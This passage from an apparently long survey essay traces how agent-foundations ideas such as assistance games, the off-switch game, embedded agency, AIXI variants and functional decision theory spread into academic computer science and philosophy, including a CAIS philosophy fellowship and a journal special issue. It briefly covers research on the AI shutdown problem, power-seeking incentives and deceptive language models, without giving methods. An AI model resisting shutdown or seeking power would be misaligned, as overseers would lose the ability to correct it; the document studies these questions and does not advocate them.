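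Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal, which draws on law, is to build machines that can consult a community's norms as people do. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its way, while a human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it. Courts and customs fill the gaps in her contract, and she can work out what they would require. Giving the robot a rule against breaking things would not solve the problem, because the vase would not matter if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

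The analogy has a gap, because the mover both knows what the norms require and has a reason to comply, since she could lose her job or feel guilty. A robot that could predict a court's decision perfectly would still knock over the vase unless its objective gave that decision some weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that human agents have interests that designers of AI systems don't have to deal with at the outset, but they reply that a conflict of interest arises as soon as the machine's stated reward differs from what people want.

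*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) also discusses the comparison at length in connection with social norms, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites it. The influence has mostly run from economics to alignment research, and there is much less sign that economists have changed their theory of contracts because of AI.

### Why conferences accepted this work

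None of these papers explains why it was accepted, so the reasons have to be inferred by comparing cases. The best-supported reason is that the researchers answered existing questions in their fields, using terms those fields already used. Everitt and colleagues proved that an existing graphical test, which shows when information could help a decision-maker, cannot be improved. Two other researchers had attempted a similar proof in 1999. After a preprint of the new proof appeared, two more papers, both co-written by the causality researcher Elias Bareinboim, independently reached the same result. By contrast, nobody outside MIRI's circle was competing to prove the theorems in *Inductive Coherence*.

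Richens and colleagues similarly joined an old dispute. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behavior does not require an internal representation of the world, and AI researchers still disagree about whether to build world models into their systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. A theorem that bears on this dispute could interest readers who had never heard of AI safety.

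The form of the theorems also helped, because a machine learning reviewer knows why it matters that an agent performs nearly as well as the best possible one, or that a test finds every case it should. Readers have to be convinced that an unfamiliar standard of success matters before a proof that something meets it can impress them. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, for example, had asked why anyone should care about the sequences in *Inductive Coherence*.

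The authors' employers probably mattered less for acceptance than they seem to. The main AI conferences generally hide authors' names from reviewers, although a preprint often reveals them. UAI also accepted the paper on the grain of truth problem, which had two authors from MIRI and used the standard theory of reinforcement learning. A well-known affiliation may do more to attract readers after publication. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the first two papers on assistance games, also co-wrote the best-known AI textbook.

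Examples from real products seem to have helped the work spread. The survey of causal machine learning uses the recommender example, which any social media user can understand. But publication did not require such examples, since NeurIPS accepted a paper about paperclips and staples, and IJCAI accepted one about a robot with an off switch.

None of these models requires an agent to reason about its own source code or to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI considered these problems among the most important, but leaving them out made it much easier to use standard tools. The clearest example is the off-switch game, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the shutdown problem from MIRI and changed the robot's goal so that they could solve it with a familiar theorem about the value of information. They took up the problem out of concern for safety and acknowledged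 support from Open Philanthropy, but a reviewer could check the result without sharing that concern.

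## Embedded agency in university and industry computer science

Causal diagrams and assistance games leave the agent outside the world it reasons about. Several groups of computer scientists, at universities and at Google, have tried to model the agent as part of that world, a problem Demski and Garrabrant called embedded agency. Some took it up out of concern about AI safety and others because of difficulties in reinforcement learning.

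### Why AIXI does not fit inside its own world

Most of this work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program can describe (strictly, every one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). Each environment ν starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts what AIXI sees. If AIXI takes action *a*, its probability for the next percept *e*, an observation together with a reward, is the weighted average

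ξ(*e* | *a*) = Σ_ν w(ν) × ν(*e* | *a*)

Suppose only two environments are left, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. If pressing a button gives a reward half the time in the first and always in the second, AIXI's probability of a reward is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If the button does give a reward, the second environment's share rises to 0.2/0.6, about 33%. AIXI uses these averages to choose the plan with the highest expected reward over its whole future.

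Nobody can run AIXI, because its choices are even harder to compute than the environments it considers. AIXI therefore can't appear in any of those environments. If the real world contains a second AIXI, none of the environments the first one considers matches the world, and the theorem that its predictions will become accurate no longer applies.

A smaller agent has a similar problem, because it can't keep a complete record of its own memory and still have room for the rest of the world. It may know its own source code, but it can't always work out what the code will do before it acts. If the agent is part of the world, a complete model of the world also has to predict the agent's actions. AIXI never predicts its own actions. It treats them as inputs from outside the world, like those of the video-game player mentioned earlier.

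### Predicting your own actions

The obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the repaired agent joint AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they found that nobody had proved the usual assumption that it would fail.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this pattern, but they prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns it.

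A simplified case with two programs shows how this can happen. Program P treats the actions as coin tosses but predicts that the reward will copy the action. Program Q predicts every action correctly but treats the rewards as coin tosses. In each round, P gives what happened a probability of 1/2 × 1 and Q gives it 1 × 1/2, so their relative weights are the same after every round. If they start with equal weight, Q has twice P's weight after each action and before the reward. The predictor then gives the correct reward a probability of only 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, however many rounds have passed. If some program can generate the actions, the real predictor also includes programs that predict both actions and rewards correctly, so the failure requires actions that no program can generate.

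Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 at every step removes part of the problem. Normally the predictor leaves some probability unassigned, to allow for programs that stop producing output. With the rescaling, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open.

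The negative result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, may never produce a harmful sequence. They call another repair, reflective AIXI, "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)". MIRI's researchers built it by giving the agent and its environments access to a reflective oracle, which makes the agent's behavior no harder to compute than the environments on its list.

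### A universe that includes the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give the most developed theory of embedded agency so far in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Most of them work at Google, and Hutter is a co-author. They began with a practical problem in standard reinforcement learning, which repeats what worked in the past even though that is a poor guide when the other agents are learning too. To predict those agents, an agent has to consider what they predict about it, so it needs to model itself as they would.

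Their agent has beliefs about "universes" instead of environments. A universe is a process that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs on both, so its own choice can be evidence about what others will do.

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent gives probability *s* to universes in which the other player runs the same program, and otherwise expects the other player to cooperate half the time. Before deciding, it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect. The other player cooperates with probability (1 + *s*)/2 if the agent cooperates and (1 − *s*)/2 if it defects, so the agent's expected score is 1 + *s* for cooperating and 2 − *s* for defecting.

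| Probability that the other player runs the same program | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The agent cooperates when *s* is above one half. This is evidential decision theory (EDT), which Meulemans and colleagues explicitly adopt. They think causal decision theory is right for an agent that is outside the system it models, but that an embedded agent would ignore evidence by using it. Levinstein and Soares had pointed out a drawback of EDT, which is that an agent that follows it pays the sender of the termite letter.

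They also claim to get much of the benefit claimed for functional decision theory (FDT) without its impossible suppositions. Their agent doesn't know for certain which program it is running, so it can consider acting differently without supposing that mathematics is different. Kocurek's solution for human agents works for much the same reason. But it requires the agent to give every possible action a probability above zero, which excludes an agent that has read its own code and worked out what it will do.

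Their basic theorem is about prediction. Let ρ be the agent's mixture of universes and υ the true universe, which includes the agent. Suppose there is a constant *c* > 0 such that, for every possible history *h*,

ρ(*h*) ≥ *c* × υ(*h*)

Then, with probability 1, the agent's predictions about the entire future come arbitrarily close to the truth. For example, if the true universe starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the agent can never give the actual history less than a thousandth of its true probability. It therefore can't keep giving each new event half its true probability, because after ten events it would have given the history only 1/1,024 of its true probability. The theorem doesn't require the world to stay the same over time, so it suits a world full of learners.

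This condition, the "grain of truth" from game theory, is harder to meet here than in the original problem because the true universe includes the agent's behavior, which depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If we adjust those beliefs to include the true universe, the agent behaves differently and the true universe changes. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles and also with a new construction, a universal predictor that the programs it predicts can consult.

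They use the theorem to show that agents that meet the condition end up close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how other agents' choices correlate with its own. Copies that cooperate with each other can be in such an equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

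The theory shows that cooperation between similar agents can be stable and rational given their own beliefs, but it doesn't show that they will cooperate, because the same is true of almost any other behavior. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its usual behavior would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never depart from that behavior and never find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make any deterministic policy look best to the agent that follows it. Making the agent try actions at random could correct such beliefs, but an agent that experiments freely may also disable itself.

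Their argument that agents should expect others to resemble them has a similar limit. A universe with two copies of one long program takes little more code to describe than a universe with one copy, so a preference for short programs favors the two-copy universe over any particular universe with two unrelated long programs. They prove that such a preference always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the world. But there are a great many unrelated programs, and the proof doesn't show that the agent will give a copy the probability of more than one half that it needs to cooperate in the example above.

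Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their ideal agents are incomputable, and any real system would probably violate the grain of truth condition, with unknown effects on its predictions. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, which they describe as a form of "precomputed consistency". The theory also does not explain how an agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure or goals.

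### Learning in a world too complicated to model

Another approach does not require a complete description of the world. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, called arms. Each of its hypotheses only limits what an arm can do, and an adversary chooses what happens within those limits. One hypothesis might be that arm A gives an average reward of 0.5 while arm B gives somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. Someone who knew only this could guarantee an average of 0.5 a round by playing A. The learner's regret is how far its total reward falls short of that guarantee, which comes to 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

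In their main result, the learner runs in polynomial time and its regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average shortfall per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of *T*^(2/3) themselves, and they report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √*T*.

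The result requires the possible outcomes to form a ball and the hypotheses to be linear constraints. If the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by the probabilities of several alternatives, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. The setting is also simple, because each arm's guarantee never changes and a bad choice does no lasting damage. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) covers some problems with lasting consequences, but does not show that a computer could solve them in reasonable time.

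Kosoy and Pathak still consider the grain of truth problem open, but Meulemans and colleagues write that Leike's group and Wyeth and colleagues solved it for agents outside their environments. The disagreement is probably about what counts as a solution. Kosoy and Pathak want a "general and natural" class of strategies, and the shared oracle may not count as natural.

At the University of Alberta, the question of embedded agency came from continual learning, the study of agents that should never stop learning. Researchers there had proposed the "big world hypothesis", that the world is always bigger than the agent, so the agent should keep adapting. Experimenters usually imitate this by rather arbitrarily limiting an agent's memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the agent a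 small part of the computation that runs the world, which limits the agent automatically.

They illustrate such a world with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbors. To predict one cell a single step ahead, an observer needs to know the states of 9 cells. For two steps it needs 25, and for a hundred steps 201² = 40,401. An agent made of finitely many cells will therefore always depend on things it has not seen.

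Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such agents, "interactivity", which rewards behavior that is complex but that the agent can predict from its past. An agent scores badly if it always does the same thing, because its behavior is too simple, or if it acts at random, because it can't use its past to predict what it will do. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep their scores up, while networks without nonlinear steps did better as they grew. Interactivity is a useful test of whether a system can keep learning, but hardly anyone would want it as an AI system's main goal.

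At Carnegie Mellon, Oesterheld and Conitzer have focused on agents whose environment contains predictions of them. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem for the bounded agents described earlier. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, although each tries to maximize only its reward in the current round. They can also learn to defect, or to exploit each other half the time for 1.5 points each. The group also studies players that forget, like a program restarted without its memory. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Emanuel Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and others analyze how hard it is to compute equilibria for such players.

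### Sharing a problem or only a name

Many of these papers cite Demski and Garrabrant, but the citation is a poor guide to how much they owe to agent foundations.

| Paper | Question it started from | Cites *Embedded Agency*? | What it takes from agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyeth and Hutter | Does AIXI fail if it models its own actions? | No | The claim it tests, and reflective AIXI |
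| Meulemans and colleagues | How can agents learn among other learners? | Yes | Reflective oracles, which it extends |
| Kosoy and Pathak | How can a learner cope when its hypotheses are incomplete? | Yes | The view that alignment depends on this question |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | What makes continual learning necessary? | Yes | The picture of an agent inside its environment |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | How should an agent choose without logical omniscience? | Yes | Ideas from logical induction |

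Wyeth and Hutter address embedded agency most directly, though they don't cite Demski and Garrabrant. Lewandowski and colleagues do cite them, but they adopted the vocabulary of embedded agency for a problem they already had, and could have stated and proved nearly the same results in the language of the big world hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues also had their own problem, but they needed MIRI's mathematics to solve it, which is much stronger evidence of uptake.

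Academics had also used the word "embedded" before Demski and Garrabrant's posts. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" in 2012, six years earlier. In their most extreme model, the agent is only some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

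Other researchers study what an agent is without starting from AIXI or from safety. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues begin with Daniel Dennett's puzzle about whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. They argue that the answer always depends on a chosen frame of reference, because each property that earlier theorists considered essential to agency depends on one. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind. The acknowledgments of *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) thank several of the group along with an "Agency team", so their interest in the subject seems to be lasting.

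Independent and university research also overlap. Kosoy lists both the Technion, a university in Haifa, and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory as affiliations. Her paper with Pathak received funding from a British government agency and from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Wyeth worked on joint AIXI at the University of Waterloo with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds a good deal of AI safety research, and Meulemans and colleagues thank him for his comments. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) cites both the Google and the Alberta papers, so a newcomer can now reach the subject through machine learning without reading anything by MIRI.

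These groups have mostly studied how an embedded agent should predict and choose. They have done much less work on how an agent can trust a smarter successor or change itself without losing its goals, two problems that were among MIRI's main reasons for studying embedded agency. Wyeth and Hutter, for example, say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would handle self-improvement, because the agent already has unlimited computing power.

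## Fellowships, special issues and conferences that recruit academics, 2022–2026

Several groups studying embedded agency started from a problem in their own field, but some philosophers came to agent theory because an organization worried about AI risk offered them time and money to work on it. Since 2022 such organizations have recruited philosophers, scientists and mathematicians through fellowships, special journal issues, conferences and lists of open problems. A good part of the recent philosophical literature on AI agents came out of these efforts, so it is a less direct measure of academic interest.

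### The philosophy fellowship of 2023

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, advertised a position on a job site for philosophers under the title *Research Fellow*. It offered philosophy PhD students and graduates $80,000 for seven months in San Francisco, from January 9 to August 4, 2023, and required no experience with AI. This was generous compared with the Vitalik Buterin postdoctoral fellowship for people already planning to work on AI safety, which paid $80,000 for a whole year, according to *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*.

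CAIS suggested that fellows ask how advanced AI could threaten humanity, how to avoid giving agents an incentive to seek power, and whether existing arguments about AI risk had substantial flaws. It did not suggest logical uncertainty, program games or functional decision theory.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates the grant to February 2023, a month after the program began. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had advertised eight places but took 12 philosophers. At the advertised rate, their stipends would have cost $960,000, about two-thirds of the grant. The center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest speakers, including the philosopher Lara Buchak and Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Open Philanthropy in its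 2016 review of MIRI.

The Center for AI Safety (2023), which organized the fellowship, reports that by the end of 2023 the fellows had written 21 papers and started three workshops at philosophy conferences, two books and a special issue of a journal. Its count doesn't separate published papers from drafts. One of the earliest papers, Elliott Thornley's "There Are No Coherence Theorems", appeared six weeks into the program. The fellows also posted drafts on the Alignment Forum, as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, to get comments from safety researchers.

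Several fellows have stayed with the subject. In spring 2025 Thornley led a part-time project on decision theory for the Future Impact Group (FIG). William D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the areas of AI safety where philosophers can contribute most. Simon Goldstein, now at the University of Hong Kong, co-wrote the first paper in a new open-access journal on the philosophy of AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later replied to their critics in the same journal, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). Fellows who left are harder to identify, since philosophers who return to an old subject don't usually announce it.

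An organizer wrote in the comments on *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety* that CAIS would be excited to run the program again if it went well. CAIS's later AI and Society fellowship is a three-month program for academics in law, economics, international relations and similar fields, according to the University of Georgia School of Law, one of whose professors joined.

### What the special issue contained

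In June 2023 CAIS called for papers on AI safety for a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, a leading general philosophy journal, with a deadline of November 1. The editors were Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of the fellows, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. The special issue seems to be volume 182, issue 7 (2025). The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 papers in it, all about AI. The issue opens with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What is AI safety?* (2025), which argues that any work to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, counts as AI safety.

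The table sorts the papers by subject, judging mainly by their titles, and gives the one author that the library lists for each.

| Subject | Number | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal agent theory | 6 | Bales, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*; Gallow, *Instrumental divergence*; Goldstein, *Shutdown-seeking AI*; Neth, *Off-switching not guaranteed*; Sharadin, *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence*; Thornley, *The shutdown problem* |
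| Ethics, welfare or policy | 10 | D'Alessandro, *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*; Gabriel, *A matter of principle?*; Hong, *Group prioritarianism*; Lloyd, *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*; Long, *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*; Millière, *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*; Rudolph, *Bias, machine learning, and conceptual engineering*; Tarsney, *Deception and manipulation in generative AI*; Tubert, *Existentialist risk and value misalignment*; Zhi-Xuan, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* |
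| Other subjects, mostly the size and nature of AI risk | 6 | Boudry, *The selfish machine?*; Cappelen, *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*; Harding, *What is AI safety?*; Kasirzadeh, *Two types of AI existential risk*; Levinstein, *Still no lie detector for language models*; Thorstad, *Against the singularity hypothesis* |

Lloyd's paper on bargaining and Zhi-Xuan's on preferences could also count as agent theory, which would raise the first group to eight, while a reader who wanted theorems would probably remove Sharadin's. However the papers are sorted, agent theory is a minority of the issue, and the papers on it concern utility, power-seeking and shutdown. No title mentions logical uncertainty, functional decision theory or programs that read each other's code. Levinstein, who had co-written the main published defense of functional decision theory, contributed a paper on detecting lies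 in language models.

### Recruitment or independent interest

The special issue may show only that CAIS recruited well, since CAIS set it up and its director and one of its fellows edited it. CAIS's news page for the fellowship lists at least seven of the issue's 22 listed authors: D'Alessandro, Gallow, Goldstein, Harding, Long, Sharadin and Thornley. These seven wrote four of the six papers on agent theory, but only three of the other sixteen. Philosophers outside the fellowship mostly wrote about ethics or AI risk in general.

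The issue was also probably easier to get into than the journal normally is. CAIS reported more than 30 submissions. If that means fewer than 40, and if the 22 papers all came from that pool, the journal published more than half of what it received, whereas leading philosophy journals reject most submissions. (Authors who answer a specialized call may well send in better-matched papers, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove low standards.)

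Gallow, Sharadin and Thornley all received CAIS funding and criticized the existing literature, as CAIS's advertisement had asked. It is also unclear how many minds the fellowship changed. Kirk-Giannini had already turned part of his research toward AI and ethics in graduate school, according to Rutgers, his university. For someone like him, a fellowship mainly provides time to do the research, and some of these papers might have appeared anyway, a few years later.

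New subfields also commonly begin this way. Historians usually date AI to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation helped fund. Philosophy editors often choose their contributors. *Philosophical Studies* published an earlier special issue on AI, and Lazar (2024) announced it and its first eight papers in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies*. The call for papers, *Normative Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, accepted submissions by invitation only, so the issue was less open than the one CAIS organized.

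This is a good reply to the view that funding discredits the papers. But the number of papers still doesn't measure demand, because money and invitations raise it whether or not other philosophers care. Better evidence would be work that continued after the fellowship ended, by philosophers whom no safety organization had paid. Some evidence suggests that the journal's interest in AI has lasted. Gordon (2025), in *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, extended the deadline for another issue to October 2025, and Philosophical Studies' *Generative AI Companions* (2026) called for papers on what companion chatbots are and whether people should form relationships with them. In July 2025 the journal also published Jakob Stenseke's paper on whether people should avoid openly discussing how to control a superintelligent AI. But none of this is formal agent theory, and the paper on the timing problem,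 which is closer to it, came out of another funded program.

### Programs for scientists and mathematicians

PIBBSS recruits more widely, from fields that study intelligent behavior in natural systems. It held its first summer fellowship in 2022. In 2023 it paired 18 fellows with 11 mentors and brought them together for a six-week residency. The organizers judged that these fellows produced more research than the first group, including some on updateless decision theory, but that mentors had too little time. Iliad, which organized the 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon, also runs the month-long Iliad Intensive, a full-time course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists.

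The British government also funds some of this research. Levine lists the UK AI Security Institute among the funders a mathematician new to the field might approach, and a government agency helped pay for Kosoy and Pathak's work on robust learning.

Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, wrote his survey of September 2026 to recruit working mathematicians with no experience of AI safety. He arranges the material by branch of mathematics so that readers can find their own. He wants mathematicians to care about AI risk, whereas MIRI had hoped in 2013 that they would work on its problems without caring about it. He contrasts "civic" mathematicians, who choose problems by how much the answers might help humanity, with "artisanal" ones, who prove theorems for their beauty, and "industrial" ones, who use AI to prove more theorems. He adds that one person can be all three.

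The survey offers eight open problems:

| Branch | Question |
|---|---|
| Logic | How long can a proof that relies on Löb's theorem become? |
| Probability and causality | How many of an agent's actions must we see to work out its model of the world? |
| Algebra | When can we recover the concepts a neural network stores from its internal activity? |
| Algebra | How much accuracy does a network lose if its concepts are easier to tell apart? |
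| Algebra | Which of several possible algorithms does a network learn for multiplying in a group? |
| Analysis and geometry | Are the geometrically simplest solutions also ones that people can read? |
| Analysis and geometry | Does a measure of a network's complexity climb in steps as its error falls in steps? |
| Analysis and geometry | When does a network trained to reach a coin learn to "move right" instead? |

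Only the first two are close to agent foundations. The other six are about trained neural networks, probably because that is where most safety researchers now think work is needed.

The logic problem is a smaller version of the question of how much computation two FairBots need to guarantee that they cooperate. Levine asks how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be, given a proof of the theorem's condition that is *k* symbols long. A newcomer can start by programming two simple agents and recording the smallest computation limit at which they cooperate.

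The second problem builds on Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent's choices reveal its causal model. Their method assumes we know the agent's policy exactly. In the example of guessing whether a patient is ill, if the agent sometimes randomizes and an observer sees only its individual guesses, the observer can only estimate the point at which the agent switches. Levine asks how many observations are needed to recover an accurate model, and suggests starting with diagrams of two variables.

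Levine introduces program games with their most surprising result, that two FairBots cooperate, and proves it in a few lines. He then presents logical induction as the natural next step, for an agent that needs some degree of confidence about an unfamiliar program before it has a proof. He explains logical induction in one paragraph, and none of the eight problems is about it.

He is more even-handed about what an agent is, describing both the utility maximizer of economics and the "active predictor" of theoretical neuroscience, whose goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. Its surprise at an observation is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives that observation. If it gives a normal body temperature probability 0.9 and a low one 0.1, the surprises are about 0.1 and 2.3, so it puts on a coat to keep warm. It favors plans with low expected surprise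 and plans that should bring it information. Levine shows that minimizing expected surprise alone is equivalent to maximizing a particular kind of utility.

Levine relies on the money pump for circular preferences to explain why anyone should expect agents to maximize utility. He criticizes this model of agents for assuming unlimited computing power, but doesn't mention the objection about incomplete preferences or cite any of the philosophers who developed it. A mathematician recruited by the survey would not learn from it that philosophers recruited three years earlier had disputed one of its starting points.

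The survey is less than a month old, so it is too early to say whether it has drawn anyone into the field, but preparing it exposed a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. In July 2026 Levine had the AI model Claude Fable draft about 200 pages of open problems overnight, and found the gap by having another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check them. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis later that month, and Duclaux and colleagues have verified a version of the theorem in Lean, for a proof system designed for the purpose. If nobody noticed the gap in the seven years after the article appeared, few of the people who cited the theorem can have worked through its proof.

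## Why uptake differed from case to case

The table shows how much scholars outside the safety community have used each of eight ideas. The last column covers arguments against the ideas but not corrections to proofs.

| Idea | Published | Cited | Built on | Argued against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional decision theory (FDT) | One journal article; a journal rejected the longer paper | Yes | By Kocurek | Yes, mostly in online posts |
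| Logical induction | Short version only | Yes | By a few computer scientists | In part, by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh |
| Löbian cooperation (FairBot) | Workshop and journal | Yes | Yes, by computer scientists | No rebuttal found |
| Ontological crises | No academic venue found | None found | None found | None found |
| Coherence and power-seeking | AI conference and philosophy journals | Yes | By Tarsney | Yes, in journals |
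| Causal incentives | AI conferences | Yes | Yes | On what counts as an agent |
| Assistance games | AI conferences | Yes | Yes | On when a robot should defer |
| Embedded agency | Not the original posts | Yes | Yes, mainly through reflective oracles | No rebuttal found |

Some entries overstate uptake outside AI safety, because a few of the people who built on this work, such as Tom Everitt, also worked on AI safety. The first column does not predict the others well. FDT appeared in a leading philosophy journal, but few philosophers have built on it. Computer scientists cite *Embedded Agency* even though it was never published in a journal.

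### The charge of reinvention

Critics often accuse alignment researchers of redoing work that academics have already done. The forum post *Alignment Gaps* argues that failing to engage with established research "risks to reinvent the wheel" and denies earlier researchers credit. One example it gives is a preprint on making AI safe through debate that omits about two decades of research on argumentative debates and dialogue games. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a similar complaint from researchers in natural language processing, who say that newcomers studying the inner workings of AI models tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

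Neither example comes from agent foundations, where the complaints are about particular papers. Schwarz named two precursors that the longer FDT paper left out. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) quotes a reviewer who thought an existing framework for delayed feedback would have been "completely sufficient" for *Asymptotic Convergence*. One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers found that paper's proof complicated, and couldn't tell how much of this was due to "insufficient acquaintance with the relevant literature".

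People inside the community have made the same point. *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia* (Muehlhauser 2012) linked timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, to earlier versions of causal decision theory (CDT) that also used causal graphs. Muehlhauser was then running the institute that became MIRI.

Defenders have given several answers. Soares said that MIRI cared about how its problem differed from the standard one, and that most of the usual simplifications would have removed those differences. The forum post *Philosophy*, which calls the field a "diseased discipline", argues that it is sometimes best to ignore past confusions, because people with traditional training tend to adjust old ideas when they should start again. According to the post, Yudkowsky made most of his philosophical progress alone, while trying to solve problems in AI, and only later looked for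 the standard position closest to his own. *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* disagrees. It places the community's approach within an existing movement in philosophy, points to related work in formal epistemology, and concludes that rationalists "need not dismiss or avoid philosophy".

Starting alone may help researchers avoid old mistakes, but it doesn't justify omitting precursors from a paper. Philosophers who knew Gauthier's theory needed an explanation of how FDT differed from it before they could judge what was new. Soares's answer is stronger because he could point to an example where the standard method fails, but that case has to be made separately for each paper.

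The charge fits some of the eight ideas much better than others.

| Relation to earlier work | Ideas | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Credited the main precursors | Logical induction, assistance games, embedded agency | Garrabrant and colleagues left out defensive forecasting |
| Missed a precursor or barely mentioned it | FDT, ontological crises | Economists who study unawareness mostly ask about beliefs, not goals |
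| Proved something new about an old problem | Löbian cooperation, power-seeking, causal incentives | The coherence argument itself relies on the much older money pump |

Only FDT comes close to simply reinventing earlier work, and even it added something to its precursors. MIRI's researchers knew the academic work on embedded agents early on. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares borrowed Orseau and Ring's phrase "space-time embedded intelligence" for the title of a conference paper.

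The ideas in the last row were taken up more than the rest, perhaps because specialists can immediately use a new theorem about a familiar problem. Failure to credit precursors explains little of the difference in uptake. The published FDT article discussed precursors about as briefly as the rejected paper did, and Pettigrew did not cite Garrabrant and colleagues even though they discussed Hacking generously.

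### Explanations that the cases support

The longer FDT paper, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the best-documented case of work that fell below a field's standards. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz faults it for unclear writing, for overlooking precursors, and for criticizing CDT while ignoring almost all of its many detailed formulations. The paper mentions only Pearl's, which Schwarz considers comparatively sketchy.

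A single rejection is weak evidence about a paper's quality. Schwarz puts the acceptance rate at highly ranked philosophy journals below 5%, so even a paper with four times the average chance of acceptance would be rejected more than 80% of the time. Good scholarship doesn't guarantee readers. Barasz and colleagues credited the game theorists who came before them, but there is little sign that economists have used FairBot.

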